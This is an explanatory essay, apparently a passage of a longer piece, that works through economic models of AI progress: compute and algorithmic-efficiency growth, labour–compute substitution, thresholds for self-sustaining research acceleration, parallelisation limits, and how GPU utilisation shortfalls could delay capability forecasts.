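yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, E is experiment compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. The constant β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ describes how much extra experiment compute helps. If E grows steadily, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast as E on a logarithmic scale. The growth of the time horizon is then

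γ × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E)

where γ is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more effective compute. If C and E both grow at the same rate, halving that rate halves the whole expression. The time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven. These growth rates are logarithmic, so half of fivefold growth is about 2.2-fold a year (the square root of 5).

The result requires γ to stay constant as models grow. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because each family includes models of several sizes trained with nearly the same recipe. On logarithmic scales, time horizons rose in a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though they levelled off somewhat at the highest compute. The estimated γ was about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.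 Two families are not much evidence, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. An AI that completes one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. One that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. The delay is longer at 80% because more of the wait falls in the years of slow growth.

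So far, the model has no researchers or engineers in it. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add labour as an input to algorithmic progress, with a share of 0.67, and leave the other 0.33 to experiment compute. They set λ/β to 0.95 and let staff grow 1.6-fold a year. With fivefold growth in compute, whose natural logarithm is 1.61, the calculation is as follows (γ cancels out):

| | Compute grows fivefold a year | Compute growth halves |
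|---|---|---|
| Compute: growth × (1 + 0.95 × 0.33) | 2.11 | 1.06 |
| Staff: 0.47 × 0.95 × 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Total | 2.41 | 1.36 |

The total falls by 44%, close to Whitfill and colleagues' figure of about 45%, so adding people to the model makes little difference to the effect of a compute slowdown. In the model, staff growth accounts for only about an eighth of past progress (0.30 out of 2.41), so a complete hiring freeze would slow the time horizon's growth by about 12%.

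This effect is surprisingly small, but the labour term covers only work that improves algorithms. Engineers who keep a cluster running affect C, which is an input to the model. To estimate C, Whitfill and colleagues converted OpenAI's spending from dollars to FLOP, which meant guessing which GPUs the company used, what it paid for them and what share of their peak speed it achieved. Engineering affects their forecast through that last guess.

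If true utilisation stays constant, a wrong guess about it doesn't change the estimated growth rate of compute. Assuming 40% instead of 20%, for example, doubles the compute figure for every year. But if OpenAI's utilisation had halved between 2018 and 2025, its compute would have grown about 6% slower than constant utilisation implies. For future years, Whitfill and colleagues assume that FLOP per dollar will keep rising at its past rate. Cheaper chips account for most of that rise, but engineers also have to keep the chips busy.

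### Algorithms that need large training runs

All these models multiply algorithmic efficiency by compute, which implies that a laboratory can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compare this with an extreme alternative:

capability = A × T

capability = min(A, T) × T

T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Suppose A and T both start at 10, in arbitrary units, so capability is 100 in both versions. If researchers raise A to 100 while T stays at 10, capability rises to 1,000 in the first version but stays at 100 in the second, where the new algorithms help only once the laboratory has more training compute. When T also reaches 100, capability is 10,000 in both versions.

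Cunningham and colleagues wrote the second version to illustrate a finding by Gundlach's group that the largest algorithmic gains grew with the size of the training run. They consider this finding conclusive evidence against the simple product. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because laboratories kept giving them larger runs. If compute stopped growing, people or AI systems might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs.

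Engineering failures reduce capability more in the second version. If A and T are both 100 and problems with the cluster cut useful training compute to 10, capability falls tenfold in the first version and a hundredfold in the second. The drop is larger in the second because the laboratory also loses the benefit of algorithms that need a larger run.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues also ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating without more human labour or training compute. Better AI would have to improve algorithms, producing still better AI, and these gains would have to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks.

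Their threshold for self-sustaining progress comes from two estimates. The first is the return to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is that multiplying effective compute by e (about 2.7) raises a model's ECI by about 6.5 points. Progress therefore becomes self-sustaining if each extra point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet the threshold, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

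Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by starting from February 2025, when they assume AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the Claude model of that month, so the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported works out to about 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). This probably overstates the gain, so they conclude that progress was not yet self-sustaining.

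The gap between 9% and 15% is uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess for all stages of training, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%. But if the true productivity gain is twofold, the estimate would fall to about 4%. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold a year now that laboratories run so many coding agents, which would raise the threshold.

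The 9% is an average over more than a year, so it would miss a recent increase. According to figures the AI Futures Project collected, the speed-up Anthropic's staff reported rose from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months. If ECI had risen at its usual 15 points a year, that would be about 14% per point. But the model behind the later figure was unusually capable, so the true increase per point was smaller. The two surveys also asked different groups of people. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to keep rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

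### Whether labour and compute are complements

If AI gives a laboratory ten times as much research labour, the benefit depends on how well labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to compute and the laboratory responds by using 2% more labour per unit of compute, the elasticity is 2. An elasticity of zero means the laboratory needs the two in fixed proportions. Economists usually call inputs complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

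Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. This form, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, has an elasticity of exactly 1. A more general formula keeps the same weights and lets the elasticity σ vary:

progress = (0.55 × labour^ρ + 0.45 × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

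If compute stays fixed and labour and compute both start at 1, the results are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Progress with 10 times the labour | Progress with 100 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times as fast | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 3.5 times | 13 times | None |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 35 times | None |

The choice of elasticity changes the results only moderately if labour grows tenfold, but by a factor of 16 if it grows a hundredfold. Past data can't easily show which elasticity is right, because laboratories have never had a hundred times as much labour for the same compute.

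Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative price of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. Extra researchers can learn a lot from a fixed supply of compute if tests on small models reliably predict what will happen in large ones, but a shortage of chips will soon limit them if each test has to be nearly as big as the final run.

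Some systems engineering clearly needs large tests. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes the total number of operations an experiment uses from the amount of hardware it needs at one time. Researchers may be able to test a better way of dividing a model among chips without training the whole model, but they still need many GPUs. A ten-minute test on 50,000 GPUs uses only about 8,300 GPU-hours, but an engineer with 100 GPUs can't run it, however long they wait. Labour and compute are therefore probably stronger complements in this kind of engineering than in AI research as a whole.

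The dispute affects how forecasters should interpret METR's study of Anthropic. Tadepalli argues that if AI made the company's researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and compute doubles software progress, but labour accounts for only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying the same split to METR's 80% attributes about 44% of the acceleration to AI, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

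Tadepalli's argument doesn't contradict METR, because it concerns compute for experiments and METR dismissed only training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Whitfill and colleagues' model includes both kinds of compute, so METR's finding doesn't refute it either. The model would predict faster progress if Anthropic's experiment compute had grown unusually fast. If it hadn't, the acceleration would count against the model, which leaves out AI labour.

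Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could get better evidence by giving randomly chosen teams more labour or more compute and comparing their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### A limit on how many researchers can work at once

A laboratory with plenty of labour and compute may be unable to use them all at once, because two teams that make the same discovery are hardly more useful than one. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that models of technological progress have left out a parameter for this, which he calls parallelisation technology. It concerns how research is divided among researchers, not how a neural network is divided among chips during training.

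Standard models allow for diminishing returns, but they still imply that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory whose owners want to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it before starting on the next. In his model, effective research input is the smaller of the research effort available and the amount that current technology can use in parallel.

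The effect on a forecast depends on how fast the second quantity grows once AI can do all the research. If it grows at least as fast as the number of automated researchers, the standard models are right. If it grows more slowly than the number of automated researchers but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later. If it grows just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

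Trammell thinks that parallelisation technology has rarely been the main constraint, so we can learn little about it from historical growth rates. Automated researchers may be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and experiment logs and start with the same knowledge. But copies of one model also share the same biases, so a hundred of them may all miss the same idea.

He identifies a real gap in the models but doesn't quantify it. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to speed up the training of a small model, and recording the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat one another's work. Until somebody does this, the parameter justifies wider error bars but offers little support for any particular delay.

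### If utilisation falls once

Three calculations show how far engineering could shift a forecast. They assume that training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate. Effective compute then grows 17.5-fold a year.

Suppose first that a laboratory's utilisation falls from 40% to 11% and stays there. This 3.6-fold loss equals nearly ten months of growth in training compute. It would equal about 11 months if training compute grew fourfold a year, the low end of the range that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and about 13 months at 3.3-fold, their figure for growth in the total supply of AI chips.

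The delay in capability can be shorter than ten months, because algorithms keep improving in the meantime. If a 3.6-fold loss affects only the final training run, it amounts to about five months of growth in effective compute. If it affects experiments equally, algorithmic progress eventually falls behind too, and the delay approaches ten months. Experiments could easily matter more than the final run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The delay is also about ten months if capability equals min(A, T) × T and training compute is the limiting factor, because better algorithms then can't make up for the loss.

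A delay of five to ten months would matter a lot to the company, but it is small compared with other uncertainties in the forecasts. Lifland's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved by more than a year and a half in one update. A forecast of when the first company will reach a milestone might not change, because a rival with better engineers could get there on time.

### If engineers fall steadily behind

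A shortage that gets worse every year lowers the growth rate, so the delay keeps increasing. This would happen if engineers could no longer keep utilisation steady as clusters grew. Meta's figures give some idea of what a moderate shortfall might look like. Even with Meta's new method of handling failures, the share of time spent on effective training was about a sixth lower on 100,000 GPUs than on 32,000.

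Suppose every tripling of a cluster cuts its useful time by another sixth, and the number of chips in the largest run triples each year. The rest of the fivefold annual growth in training compute comes from faster chips and longer runs. Useful training compute then grows about 4.2-fold a year instead of fivefold. If experiments are small enough to avoid this loss, effective compute grows 6% more slowly, and a milestone that was four years away arrives about three months late. If experiments lose the same share of useful time, growth is 11% slower and the delay is about six months.

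A much worse engineering shortage would probably not keep lowering utilisation for long. For engineering alone to halve the growth of useful compute, utilisation would have to drop by more than half every year. Starting at 40%, it would be below 2% after four years. Long before then, companies would slow their chip purchases to match the engineering available.

A forecaster would see this as slower growth in compute and might blame a shortage of money or electricity. Longer training runs make the cause harder to identify. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) attributes part of the past growth in training compute to longer runs, and doesn't expect runs to keep getting longer. Growth could therefore slow even if the engineers were doing as well as ever. Forecasters would need utilisation figures for the largest runs, as well as chip counts, to tell these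 explanations apart.

### If AI automates the engineering

Automated engineers could raise utilisation, but the gain would be limited. An increase from 40% to 74%, the ceiling in NVIDIA's test, is equivalent to less than five months of growth in training compute, and a laboratory can make it only once.

Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. It can end because an improvement reaches its ceiling, or because AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose half the cost of a training run comes from communication and half from arithmetic. If AI makes communication ten times cheaper, the whole run becomes 1.8 times cheaper. Another tenfold improvement in communication makes the run almost 2 times cheaper than it was originally, and 2 is the limit unless arithmetic also becomes cheaper.

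Agents may also run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues report a METR experiment in which an agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agent made progress cheaply at first, but its gains nearly stopped once the cost reached the low thousands of dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated labour cost of $2,500 per 1% of extra speed. The agent's results came from a single run, and newer models may do better.

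Automation could have a larger effect on research. Engineers who no longer have to repair experiments can run more of them, and AI can write the code for many at once. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1, ten times the labour makes software progress 3.5 times as fast, but if it is 0.5, progress is only twice as fast. Either way, compute eventually limits the gain. In the AI Futures Model, improvements in coding help less and less because the laboratory runs short of compute for experiments.

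More capable AI can raise that limit by earning more money for the company to spend on chips. But new data centres take time to build and need power and permission. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

A laboratory can also get more from a fixed supply of compute by choosing better experiments. In the AI Futures Model, progress can keep accelerating after AI automates all coding if research taste improves quickly enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 therefore depend more on how fast AI's research taste improves than on how well AI can keep a cluster running.
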